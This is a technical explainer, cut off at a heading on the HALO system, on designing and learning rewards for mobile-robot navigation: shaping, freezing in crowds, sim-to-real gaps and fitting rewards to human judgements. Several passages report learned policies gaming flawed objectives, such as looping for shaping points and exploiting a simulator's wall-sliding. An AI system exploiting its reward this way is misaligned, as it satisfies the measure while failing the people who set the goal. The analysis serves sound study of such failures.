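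Suppose a robot starts 5 m from its goal and moves 1 m per step. It gets 1 point for every metre closer, loses nothing for retreating, and gets 10 points for arriving. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving straight to the goal is worth 14.5 points. But the robot could also move forward a metre, back up a metre and repeat, collecting a point on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

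The best policy under this reward never delivers the parcel. The arrival bonus would have to be about 49 points to change that.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. They report that the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 m. Klassen quotes this passage in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

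Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to design a bonus without this flaw. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. In navigation, this could be minus the distance to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting (γ = 1), moving from 5 m to 4 m earns −4 − (−5) = 1, and moving back earns −5 − (−4) = −1, so the total is zero. The same is true of any loop, because the reward adds each state's potential when the robot enters and subtracts it when the robot leaves.

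With discounting at γ = 0.99, the forward step earns 1.04 and the backward step earns −0.95, or −0.9405 after discounting, so the loop earns a small net reward of 0.0995. A robot that stands still at 5 m for the same two steps earns the same amount, 0.05 + 0.99 · 0.05 = 0.0995, so shuttling has no advantage over standing still.

The general result comes from adding up the bonuses over a trip of T steps:

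[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a trip can end, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. A trip that never ends has the same total, because discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Since every policy receives the same total bonus from a given starting point, the bonus can't change which policy is best.

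It is easy to forget to set the potential to zero at the end of a trip. If a collision ends the trip and the designer leaves the potential there at minus the distance to the goal, the total bonus depends on where the robot crashed, so it can change the ranking of policies.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding any other kind of bonus risks making a worse policy score best unless the designer knows more about the environment. On a one-way track, for example, the robot can't shuttle back and forth, so rewarding only progress would be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies the same.

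This guarantee also preserves the original reward's mistakes. Adding a potential-based bonus to the crowd-navigation reward might help the robot learn faster, but the robot would still accept a 79% risk of collision.

Progress is also a poor measure of success. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50% progress, but the researchers would prefer the second for their own commutes. Similarly, a delivery robot that abandoned every parcel halfway to its destination would average 50% progress without completing a delivery.

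### Robots that freeze in crowds

Some robots stop or make unnecessary manoeuvres when their surroundings become so complex that the planner rates every path forward as unsafe. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) calls this failure the *freezing robot problem*.

A fixed distance rule can cause this on its own. Suppose two people are chatting 1.4 m apart on either side of a passage, and the robot is 60 cm wide. If it drives through the middle, it has 40 cm to spare on each side. A rule that requires 50 cm will stop it, even if the robot correctly predicts that neither person will move. A 30 cm rule would let it through, but that may be too close to someone who hasn't noticed the robot. The crowd-navigation reward likewise applies its 20 cm limit to everyone, although newer hand-written rewards include more terms for social behaviour.

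In a moving crowd, the robot also has to predict where people will go. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every system before 2010 first predicted people's movements and then planned around them. Both Chen teams say this makes the robot freeze, because the predictions spread out until they cover most of the available space.

For example, suppose three people are walking towards the robot in a corridor 6 m wide, with their centres 2 m apart. Each is 60 cm wide, which leaves gaps of 1.4 m. If the robot's uncertainty about each person's position grows by half a metre per second in every direction, the predicted gaps shrink to 40 cm after one second. A robot 60 cm wide no longer has a path it considers safe.

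Trautman and Krause (2010) argue in *Unfreezing the Robot* that more precise predictions are not the answer, because the uncertainty and the prediction of each individual "have little to do with the frozen robot problem". If the three people were walking shoulder to shoulder, a robot that knew exactly where each would go in its absence would still find no gap. In practice, someone would probably step aside as it approached. Trautman and Krause propose planning for the robot and the people together, allowing for the way they make room for one another.

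The test for a faulty reward helps to distinguish reward errors from prediction errors. In the passage, the reward is at fault because the distance rule gives the safe path a bad score even though the people stand still as predicted. Going forward in the corridor could score well if the calculation used the way people would actually respond, so the fault there is in the prediction.

Changing the weights can't correct a bad prediction, though it can hide one. Suppose the robot predicts a 40% chance of collision both with an adult who will step aside and with a child who hasn't seen it. With the crowd-navigation reward, it drives at both, because the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.5. With a penalty of 999, it stops for both. No penalty makes it continue towards the adult and stop for the child, because the planner uses the same collision probability for each.

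The 2018 crowd-navigation tests offer some evidence that the model of the crowd matters apart from the reward. They compared three learned policies with the same reward and planning module. The policy that considered each person separately had the lowest success rate. Another, which built up a representation of the whole crowd one person at a time, occasionally collided or ran out of time. The researchers' own policy, which learned how much attention to give each person, completed every trip. However, the simulated people couldn't see the robot, so this comparison doesn't show whether allowing for cooperation prevents freezing.

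Planning for cooperation also makes the collision penalty more important. A robot that expects people to step aside will move towards them. Some people won't step aside, and a penalty of only 0.25 gives the robot little reason to stop for them.

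## What do simulators and sensors add to the problem?

A robot that learns from a collision penalty by trial and error has to collide with things. An untrained policy collides often, which is unacceptable near pedestrians, so researchers usually train in a simulator. Simulation also saves time. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained each of their navigation policies for 500 million steps, which would take a real robot almost 16 years at one step per second.

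The reward is also easier to compute in a simulator. The crowd-navigation reward, for example, penalises the robot for passing within 20 cm of someone, so it depends on the distance d between them. The simulator stores every pedestrian's position, so d is exact. A real robot has to measure d with a range sensor or estimate it from camera images. If it passes someone at 15 cm but estimates 25 cm, the penalty should be 0.025, but the formula returns zero.

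A trained policy can drive without computing d, but a local planner needs d at every decision, and an engineer needs it to continue training on the real robot. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that comparing total reward in simulation and reality also requires consistent reward functions in both.

Even the distance to the goal is uncertain on a real robot, because it depends on the robot's estimate of its own position. Kadian and colleagues checked these estimates with a measuring tape in 45 tests. The average error was about 40 cm with wheel and motion sensors and 7 cm with LiDAR. Their task counted a trip as successful if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal, so a reward computed from the wheel and motion sensors could have given the arrival bonus to a robot that was still too far away.

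The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) divides its causes into differences in what the robot senses and in how it moves. The best-known example in navigation is a difference in movement.

### Sliding along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested whether a policy that beats another in simulation also beats it on a robot. They scanned a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 m and loaded the scan into Habitat, a widely used simulator of indoor spaces. They arranged cardboard boxes in three ways and chose five trips for each arrangement. Nine policies made every trip three times in the simulator and three times on a small wheeled robot, for 810 runs in total. Some policies used colour images, some a depth camera, and some depth estimated from colour images.

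The team compared success rates and also a score called SPL, which takes the length of the route into account:

SPL = average of [success · L / max(P, L)]

Here success is 1 or 0, L is the length of the shortest route and P is the length of the route the robot took. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the nine simulated scores and the nine real ones. A correlation of 1 means the real scores rise in step with the simulated ones, and 0 means the simulated scores don't help predict the real ones.

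With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, nearly every policy succeeded on almost all its simulated trips, but success on the robot varied widely. One setting accounted for much of the mismatch. When a simulated robot hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface instead of stopping. Turning this off gave much better predictions:

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between simulated and real success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
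| Correlation between simulated and real SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies that SPL ranked in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The policies had learned to use the sliding as a shortcut. Each forward action moved the robot 25 cm. If it hit a wall at 30° and kept only its motion along the wall, it would still advance about 22 cm. Repeating the action would take it around a corner without steering. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line cut through a wall, so the measured route could be shorter than any possible one. On the real robot, the bumper stops the motors at the first contact.

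The test for a faulty reward shows that the fault here is in the simulator. If the engineer scores both routes using the real robot's movements, driving into the wall makes no progress and steering around it reaches the goal. The reward therefore ranks the routes correctly, but the simulator is wrong about where driving into the wall leads. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such errors because it tries millions of actions and reinforces those that receive high reward, including shortcuts that are impossible for the real robot. A penalty for touching walls would probably have made sliding less rewarding, so a more complete reward can hide a fault in the simulator.

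The correlation of 0.844 is probably somewhat optimistic. Kadian and colleagues tried sliding on and off with 11 levels of movement noise, then reported the combination that best matched their real results. They had no second real room to check it in. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) also criticises the room for being very simple, with large boxes, an even floor and no doors.

Turning sliding off clearly made Habitat better for testing policies, but the experiment doesn't show that policies trained without sliding drive better. On the real robot, the three policies trained with sliding had an average SPL of 0.61, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. The second group also trained with noise in its movements, so the effects of sliding and noise are hard to separate.

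### The gap in 2026

Better simulators haven't removed the problem. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) tested three camera-based policies on a warehouse robot, the iw.hub, and in a detailed simulation of the building where it ran. The researchers work for Idealworks, which makes the robot, and NVIDIA, which makes the training software, so both companies had an interest in a good result.

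In the hardest test, parked robots and trolleys forced the iw.hub to weave from side to side. Each policy made about 30 real trips:

| Training data | Success in simulation | Success in the building |
|---|---|---|
| Other simulated buildings | 51.3% | 6.7% |
| The simulated copy of this building | 72.0% | 54.8% |
| The same copy, plus photorealistic versions of its images | 71.0% | 83.3% |

The last two policies performed almost equally in simulation but were 28.5 percentage points apart in the building. Their reinforcement learning used the same setup, so a difference in reward can't explain the gap. The photorealistic images apparently made the third policy better at handling the real camera's images. An engineer who saw only the simulated results would have had no reason to prefer that policy.

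Abi Hana and colleagues warn against subtracting one column from the other, because they could reproduce the obstacle positions only approximately in the building and varied the simulated version more widely. On an empty floor, all three policies succeeded on every real trip but on only 90–93% of the simulated ones. *GASE* (2026), a system that reconstructs real places for use in simulators, also had a lower success rate in simulation than on the robot in one navigation test. *GASE* attributes this to the simulator's stricter treatment of collisions, the opposite of Habitat's error.

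The policy with the highest success rate was less cautious than the one trained without photorealistic images. In the weaving test, the iw.hub's safety scanner stopped it 4.4 times per trip on average, compared with 1.7 times for the other policy. It also had some collisions, while the other had none. Success rate alone would not show this difference, just as traversal time would not show a close pass in the hospital.

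Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, measured a smaller gap between simulation and the real world on a different task. Their four-legged Spot robot searched a university floor for objects such as a fridge or a laptop and found them in 45.5% of 66 trials, compared with the method's published success rate of 53.9% in simulation. The comparison is rough because the simulated tests used homes instead of a university, different target objects and a somewhat different version of the software. Fifteen of the 36 failures came from mistaking another object for the target, and 14 from running out of time.

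### Simulated people

A simulator for crowded places also needs a model of how people react to a robot, and an error in that model can change what the policy learns. For example, the crowd-navigation reward gives 1 for arriving and −0.25 for a collision. A robot might have to choose between driving straight at someone and taking a detour worth 0.8 after discounting. If 95% of simulated people step aside, driving straight is worth 0.95 − 0.25 · 0.05 = 0.94, so the policy learns to do that. If only 60% of real people step aside, driving straight is worth 0.5 and the detour would have been better.

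In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether making simulated people more realistic produces better policies. The tasks were driving on a motorway and taking an object from someone's hand, so the results may not carry over to pedestrians. They built eight models of drivers and six of people handing over an object, trained policies against each one, and tested every policy in simulation against separately fitted versions of all the models.

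The team then asked what would happen if an engineer chose the training model with the best score on some measure of realism or variety. They expressed the loss as

regret = (best reward − reward with the chosen model) / (best reward − worst reward)

where each reward is a policy's average over all the test models. A regret of 0 means that the measure picked the most useful model, and 1 means that it picked the least useful.

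No measure was reliable across both tasks. The Fréchet distance, a common measure of the difference between real and generated data, had a regret of 0.85 for driving and 1 for handovers when the researchers compressed the trajectories with principal component analysis. When they used a neural network instead, choosing by another measure, density, gave nearly the best handover model, but density did badly in most of the corresponding driving tests.

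Policies sometimes earned more reward when they were trained against a different driver model from the one used in testing. Policies trained and tested with IDM, a driver model that almost never crashed, earned an average reward of 26.9, but policies trained against five other models earned more in the same test. Three of those five were neural networks with crash rates of 45–63%.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with difficult drivers prepares a policy for a wider range of situations. Difficulty alone isn't enough, since drivers that accelerated and steered at random crashed even more often, and policies trained with them did poorly. The averages also favour policies trained with bad drivers, because five of the eight test models crashed in more than 40% of their simulated drives. The comparison with IDM drivers avoids that bias.

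So adding realistic pedestrians to the simulator may not be enough to produce a safe policy for a delivery robot. In training, the robot might also need more frequent encounters with people who stop suddenly or don't notice it than it would have on a typical pavement. The engineer also has to choose how frequent to make these encounters, and if there are too many, the robot could learn to wait when it should go.

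### Learning from recorded drives

Offline reinforcement learning avoids the simulator by using recordings of real robots. Shah, Bhorkar and colleagues trained an early example, ReViND, on 30 hours of existing recordings from an office park (*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Visual Navigation*, 2022). Because the walls and camera images were real, the policy couldn't learn to exploit errors in simulated physics.

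Shah and colleagues still had to write the rewards. The basic reward was −1 for every step before the goal. To make the robot prefer grass, they added 0.75 for each step on it, which reduced the penalty for that step to 0.25. Ignoring discounting, a route entirely on grass could therefore be almost four times as long as a paved one and still receive a higher total reward. A bonus above 1 would have rewarded the robot for staying on the grass and never reaching the goal, so they required every step before the goal to have a negative reward.

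Shah and colleagues also needed to know which recorded steps were on grass. A program checked the colour of the pixels at the bottom centre of each image and labelled the step as grass if most fell within a chosen range. They used the same method for sunlight, but labelled pavements by hand. A colour rule is quick to write, but it could mistake a green bicycle lane for a lawn. They acknowledge that "grassy" can mean different things in different places and that sunlight varies with the season.

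On a real wheeled robot, ReViND reached four of five goals 150–500 m away, with an average grass score of 0.78 out of 1. A similar system that ignored the reward reached three, with a grass score of 0.14. Both planned over a graph of places linked by drivable routes. Without the graph, the IQL policy reached none of these goals. Training used recordings instead of a simulator, but building the graph still required driving the robot through each test area first.

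The reward for sunlight worked less well. It raised the average sun score from 0.61 to 0.68, while SPL fell from 0.87 to 0.64 because the robot took longer routes. A solar-powered robot might need that extra sunlight, but the owner of a delivery robot would probably not think it worth the longer routes. Relabelling the recordings with a smaller bonus would be easy, since it requires no new driving, but someone would still have to decide how large the bonus should be.

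A policy trained on recorded data also can't learn to drive off-road if every recording shows a robot on a road. A careful person's recordings contain few collisions or near misses, so even a well-chosen collision penalty would rarely apply. The engineer can compute a reward only from what the sensors recorded, so they couldn't use the 20 cm penalty if the recording gave no reliable distance to each person.

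### What LiDAR and cameras miss

LiDAR provides its own light, so it works in the dark. It has trouble with glass, and a LiDAR that scans a single horizontal plane can miss most of a table because it detects only the legs. Kadian and colleagues used tall cardboard boxes partly because both the LiDAR and the camera could detect them easily.

LiDAR readings also contain little information about what an object is. A crosswalk doesn't appear as an obstacle, because the paint is flat. Some LiDARs record how strongly a surface reflects, which can reveal painted lines, but the software still has to recognise what the lines mean.

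Cameras capture crosswalk stripes and the difference between a person and a door frame. But a single image doesn't give distances directly, and poor light or motion blur can hide an obstacle. Kadian and colleagues' results suggest that the missing distances hurt performance. Among policies trained with full movement noise and no sliding, average SPL on the real robot was 0.74 with a depth camera, 0.66 with depth estimated from colour images, and 0.44 with colour images alone. The colour-only policy trained with sliding and no noise scored 0.61, however, so the simulator settings also mattered.

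Depth cameras have limits too. The one on Chua and colleagues' Spot was usable only up to about 3 m, compared with 5 m in the simulation, and it missed an office's glass wall. In two trials Nav2 planned a path through the glass, Spot's own collision detection didn't react, and an operator had to stop the robot. HALO's camera-based policy mostly got through its glass hallway, so a camera can help with glass but doesn't guarantee that the robot will detect it.

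Cameras could also save money, since a robot that can navigate with them might not need LiDAR. The saving shrinks as LiDAR gets cheaper, and the sensor is only part of the expense. Chua and colleagues built a low-cost camera unit around a small Raspberry Pi computer, but sent its images over Wi-Fi to a workstation with a powerful graphics card.

The iw.hub tests are a better guide to what a company could save. The manufacturer's navigation system, which uses LiDAR, succeeded on every real trip. The best camera-based policy averaged a 91.7% success rate across four kinds of test and took 40% longer after adjusting for failed trips. The LiDAR system also had a map of the building, which the policy lacked, so the sensors don't account for the whole difference. The camera-based policy ran on the robot's existing computer, but using it in place of LiDAR navigation would not have removed the need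 for a laser sensor. The robot kept its laser safety scanner, and Abi Hana and colleagues expect a production version to need one too.

A stronger reason to use a camera is that it records things that should affect the reward but have no distinctive shape. These are hard to include in a hand-written reward. An engineer can write a penalty for coming within 50 cm of an obstacle directly in terms of LiDAR distances. ReViND used a simple colour rule for grass, but there is no comparably simple rule for deciding from pixels whether someone is waiting to cross the road or just standing beside it.

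## How can a reward be fitted to human judgement?

An engineer who can't write a rule for whether someone is waiting to cross the road can usually tell by looking. Reward learning uses that ability by fitting a reward function to people's judgements of how a robot should drive. People can demonstrate a good path, say which of two paths is better, rank several, or rate each one. Fitting the function requires a model of how a person with a given reward in mind would respond, and each kind of response has its own model.

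### Demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator was roughly maximising it. Suppose a nurse steers the robot along the 12 m detour in the hospital hall instead of the 10 m direct route past a person. If a route's cost is length + w · closeness, and closeness is 2 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, the detour has the lower cost whenever w is greater than 1. Values of 1.01 and 1,000 therefore fit her choice equally well. If the program can also change the weight on length, it can set both weights to zero, which makes all routes equally good and so trivially fits any demonstration.

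Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, narrowed the choice by requiring the demonstrated route to win clearly. Every other route gets a *loss*, such as the number of map squares it crosses that the teacher avoided, and the weights must satisfy

cost(other route) − cost(demonstrated route) ≥ loss(other route)

The method picks the smallest weights that satisfy the rule. If the direct route in the hospital has a loss of 4, then 10 + 2w − 12 must be at least 4, so w = 3. Because demonstrations may conflict, the method can also break the rule for a penalty. For example, a demonstration through the office doorway would require w to be below 0.8, so learning from demonstrations still requires separate terms for people and door frames.

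To find the weights, the program lowers the cost of squares that the teacher avoided, then plans a route using its current weights. If this route has more of some feature than the demonstrated one, the program raises that feature's cost and plans again.

Ratliff and colleagues used a teacher's example paths to learn cost maps for outdoor terrain. From a satellite image sorted into five colours, a single example path along a road produced a cost map that kept the planner on roads in a different area. A path through trees produced one that kept the planner hidden among trees. Using maps made from laser readings, they also trained a program to predict the teacher's next step directly. It typically predicted 70–85% of steps correctly, but its routes were poor. Even at 85%, the chance of getting 20 steps in a row right is about 4% if the errors are independent.

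Later that year, *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) extended the method so that the program could build new features itself. Bagnell, who worked on both papers, also worked on Crusher.

Maximum margin has trouble with inconsistent teachers. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that often no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else. They assume instead that people choose good routes more often than bad ones:

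P(route) = e^(−cost(route)) / sum of e^(−cost) over all possible routes

Each extra unit of cost makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. The program looks for the weights that make the demonstrated routes most probable. At those weights, the model's average for every feature equals the demonstrators' average. Of the many distributions over routes that match these averages, this one has the highest *entropy*, which means it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

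Suppose the nurse takes the detour on nine trips out of ten, so her average closeness is 0.2. At w = 1, both routes cost 12, and the model predicts an average closeness of 1. The program therefore raises w to about 2.2/2 + 1 = 2.1. The direct route then costs 14.2 and has a 10% chance under the model, so her one direct trip is unlikely but still possible. If she took the detour every time, a larger w would always fit better, and the program would need a penalty on large weights to stop w from growing.

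Ziebart and colleagues used 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers to learn the costs of 22 features, such as road types and left turns. They predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver took, compared with 75.3% for a maximum margin method and 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. These gains are statistically significant but small, given that the fastest-route model needed no learning. The test also measures only whether the model predicts what drivers do, and drivers sometimes take bad routes.

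Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the maximum entropy method to robots moving among pedestrians. They recorded four people walking for an hour in a room of about 11 by 8 m. To distract them from their walking, the participants were given newspaper articles to memorise, posted at different places, and they repeatedly had to avoid one another. The researchers chose features for travel time, speed, acceleration, closeness to people and obstacles, passing on the left or right, and walking through a group. The program learned the features' weights using a model that covers the paths of everyone in an encounter together.

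Ten people then watched animations and judged whether the movements were human. They accepted 79% of the real recordings, 68% of the paths from the learned model and 35% of those from a well-known hand-written model called social forces. The team also ran the learned model on a robotic wheelchair, which got past two people who were blocking a hallway. A simulated comparison used ten recorded encounters and a conventional planner with two different safety distances:

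| Planner | Closest distance to a person (m) | Average speed (m/s) | Time steps with no path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0% |
| Conventional, 0.2 m safety distance | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1% |
| Conventional, 0.8 m safety distance | 0.38 | 0.27 | 60% |

The conventional planner either passed too close to people or froze. But it also assumed that they would keep walking at a constant velocity, while the learned model predicted that they would make room. Better predictions could therefore explain much of the difference.

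All of these rewards were weighted sums. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the sum with a neural network, and Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, trained such a network on a large public dataset of pedestrians' paths. Gleave and Toyer wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a variant of the maximum-entropy method had become the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning. This variant accounts for people choosing each action before they know how later chance events will turn out.

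### Comparisons

A person who can't steer a robot well may still know which of two paths is better. The usual model for such answers is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is e²/(e² + e) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

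To fit a network, the program computes −ln P for each person's answer, where P is the probability of that answer under the network's rewards, and adjusts the network to lower the sum. If the network gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the answer "A" adds 0.31 to the sum and the answer "B" adds 1.31, so less probable answers have more influence.

The same formula works for whole paths if R(A) is the sum of the rewards at each step. Suppose two clips both begin with two seconds on open pavement, each worth 1. Clip A then shows a close pass, worth −2, and clip B shows the robot slowing down, worth 0. The totals are 0 and 2, so the model predicts that people will choose B 88% of the time. The first two seconds cancel, so the answer is evidence only about the close pass and the slowing. If the clips differed in several ways, the answer would be evidence only about the totals, and the program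 would need other comparisons to work out which moment mattered.

Researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons, mostly in small problems with hand-written features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach up to neural networks. A policy acted in a simulator while people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and a reward network learned from their answers. The policy trained on the network's current reward estimates. People could also call two clips equal. If they said they couldn't compare a pair, the system discarded it.

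Training on a reward fitted to 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. In another test, the researchers themselves answered 900 comparisons in under an hour and taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. None of them could have demonstrated a backflip with that body, and a reward for one seems hard to write by hand.

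This method requires a policy that keeps experimenting, which is a problem on a real pavement. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) instead took their clips from existing recordings and then trained the policy by offline reinforcement learning. In one simulated maze, the recordings showed only trips between random points. After a small number of comparisons, the policy learned to circle the maze anticlockwise, which no recording showed in full.

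Shin and colleagues also found that on many standard tests of offline reinforcement learning, a policy trained with every reward set to zero or another constant did about as well as one trained with the true reward, or better. In those tests, the quality of the recorded driving mattered more than the reward. A successful policy is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is good unless the researchers also show that a meaningless reward does worse.

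### Rankings and ratings

People can also put several paths in order. The *Plackett-Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best path, then the best of those left, and so on. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them first, second and third is

e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49

With two paths, this is the Bradley-Terry model. An engineer could instead split the ranking into three comparisons and multiply their probabilities, which gives 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.47. That is slightly too low, because treating the comparisons as independent leaves some probability for circular results that no ranking can produce, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

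The Plackett-Luce model handles near-duplicate paths poorly. If going straight and veering left have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of coming first. Adding a second leftward path with the same score, one centimetre from the first, lowers the chance that going straight comes first to 33%, although nobody's opinion of it has changed. Local planners generate many such near-duplicates, so it matters which paths the engineer asks people to rank.

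Ratings need the simplest model, *regression*, in which the program adjusts R to minimise the sum of (R(path) − rating)² over all rated paths. This treats the step from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5. It also assumes that a 4 means the same to everyone, which researchers can check with datasets in which several people rated the same robot paths.

Ratliff and colleagues tried something similar with places instead of paths. A trainer marked areas of a map as low, medium or high cost, and a program fitted a cost function to the marks. The trainer knew how the planner worked, corrected the marks after seeing the results, and had already seen the cost maps that maximum margin had produced. The resulting map looked right, but in a new area it gave clearly worse routes than a cost function learned from example paths. It is hard to assign costs to individual places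 so that a planner adding them up will choose the right route.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them more consistently than scores. They also tested both methods with answers computed from the true reward instead of collected from people. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a lot, but neither method was consistently better in Atari games. The computed scores contained no human inconsistency, so the experiment can't show how much worse scores from people would have been.

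### What the labels leave undetermined

Adding the same number to the total reward of every option in a comparison doesn't change the predicted probability of each choice, because e^(R + c) = e^R · e^c and the factor e^c cancels. The same is true of rankings. If two clips are both 20 steps long, adding 2 to the reward for each step adds 40 to both totals, so comparisons between clips of equal length can't be used to distinguish the original reward from the changed one. Yet the same change kept the agent on a grid from ever reaching its goal.

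Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero. The constant added to the reward did not affect which policy was best, because all their training episodes had a fixed length. It also has no effect in a local planner if all the candidate paths cover the same number of seconds. An engineer who uses a learned reward to train a policy for trips of varying length has to set the constant some other way.

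The scale of the reward is also uncertain. A fuller version of the Bradley-Terry model includes a number β for how reliably people pick the better option:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Rewards of 2 and 1 with β = 1 give a 73% chance that a person chooses the higher-reward option, and so do rewards of 20 and 10 with β = 0.1. The answers alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether people have strong preferences but answer carelessly, or have weak preferences and answer carefully. Most methods set β to 1, so the differences between the learned rewards also reflect how carelessly people answered.

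The scale of the learned reward doesn't matter if the robot uses only that reward, but it does once an engineer adds other terms. Suppose a planner combines the learned score, at HALO's weight of 1/5, with the hand-written terms for goal distance and heading. For the delivery robot, the hand-written terms assign a cost of 0.80 to brushing past the pedestrian and 1.21 to veering left. The weighted score has to favour veering by more than 0.41 to change the decision.

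| People who prefer veering | Learned difference | After weighting by 1/5 | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.20 | Brushes past |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.59 | Veers |

Both groups prefer veering, and the only difference may be that the first answered more hurriedly. Yet the robot drives differently. An engineer could correct this by changing the weight of 1/5, but that would again be tuning by hand.

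A better solution is to ask people to judge the trade-off directly. If they compare the 10 m route past the person with the 12 m detour and split evenly, then 10 + 2w = 12, so w = 1 whatever the value of β. Such comparisons can determine the relative weights of terms within the learned reward, but not the weight of a term that the engineer adds afterwards.

Demonstrations have the same problem with scale. In the maximum-entropy model, a nurse who often takes the worse route looks like one who hardly cares which route she takes. In the maximum-margin method, the engineer instead sets the scale by choosing the loss. Ratings fix both the constant and the scale, but in points on a form, so someone still has to decide how many metres of detour a point is worth.

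### The cost of a label, and the problem of danger

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, or 0.7 cents each, close to the $25 spent on computing. However, a comparison provides at most only one *bit* of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Before allowing for mistakes, a five-point rating can provide up to 2.3 bits and a ranking of five paths up to 6.9, but the ranking requires someone to look at all five paths. Longer clips helped more per comparison but less per second of video, so the researchers used the shortest clips that people could follow without needing much extra time to understand the situation.

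The effort needed to collect demonstrations varies much more. Ratliff and colleagues needed only one route drawn on a map for some of their results, and the taxi drivers were working anyway. But if a robot needs a skilled operator and a cleared test area, a demonstration could take more effort to collect than any other kind of label. Each demonstration can provide a lot of information, since it favours one route over every alternative.

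Nobody will demonstrate hitting a pedestrian. We can infer from a careful driver's routes that a collision would have been worse, but not how much worse. If those routes had no pedestrians, the weight on closeness to people could take any value, as with the lava. Ratliff and colleagues suggest letting the engineer mark certain actions as bad, or require one kind of ground to cost at least twice as much as another. This works, but it puts hand-written judgements back into the learned reward.

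People can judge a collision through comparisons, rankings or ratings without a real one taking place, because they can watch it in a simulator or look at a path drawn on a photograph. HALO's questions are about recorded images, so the robot never has to carry out the bad actions. Comparing clips from recordings, as Shin and colleagues did, is just as safe but covers only what the robot has already done.

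Even then, comparisons are poor at measuring how bad a collision is. Suppose 1,000 people all prefer stopping to hitting someone. If stopping has a reward of 0 and a collision −10, the Bradley-Terry model gives this unanimous result a probability of 96%. At −999, the probability is practically 100%. The answers barely distinguish the two penalties, but the robot behaves very differently under each. If arriving has a reward of 1, setting off scores higher than staying put when the collision risk is below about 9% with a penalty of −10, but only below 0.1% with −999.

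More answers of the same kind would hardly help. The engineer would learn more by asking whether the robot should cancel a delivery or accept a given risk of hitting someone. The risk at which people split evenly would determine the penalty for hitting someone. But a two-second clip can't show a risk of one in a thousand, so the engineer would have to describe it in words or numbers, and the answers would depend on how well people understand small probabilities.

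## How does the HALO system learn a reward, and what did its test show?

HALO, which researchers at the University of Maryland presented at the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning, applies the ranking approach to a real robot. The researchers fitted a reward to camera images from recorded drives and people's answers about those images. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on a hand-written reward, using the same learning algorithm, and drove a robot with each. Few tests compare learned and hand-written rewards so directly.

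### From recorded drives to rankings

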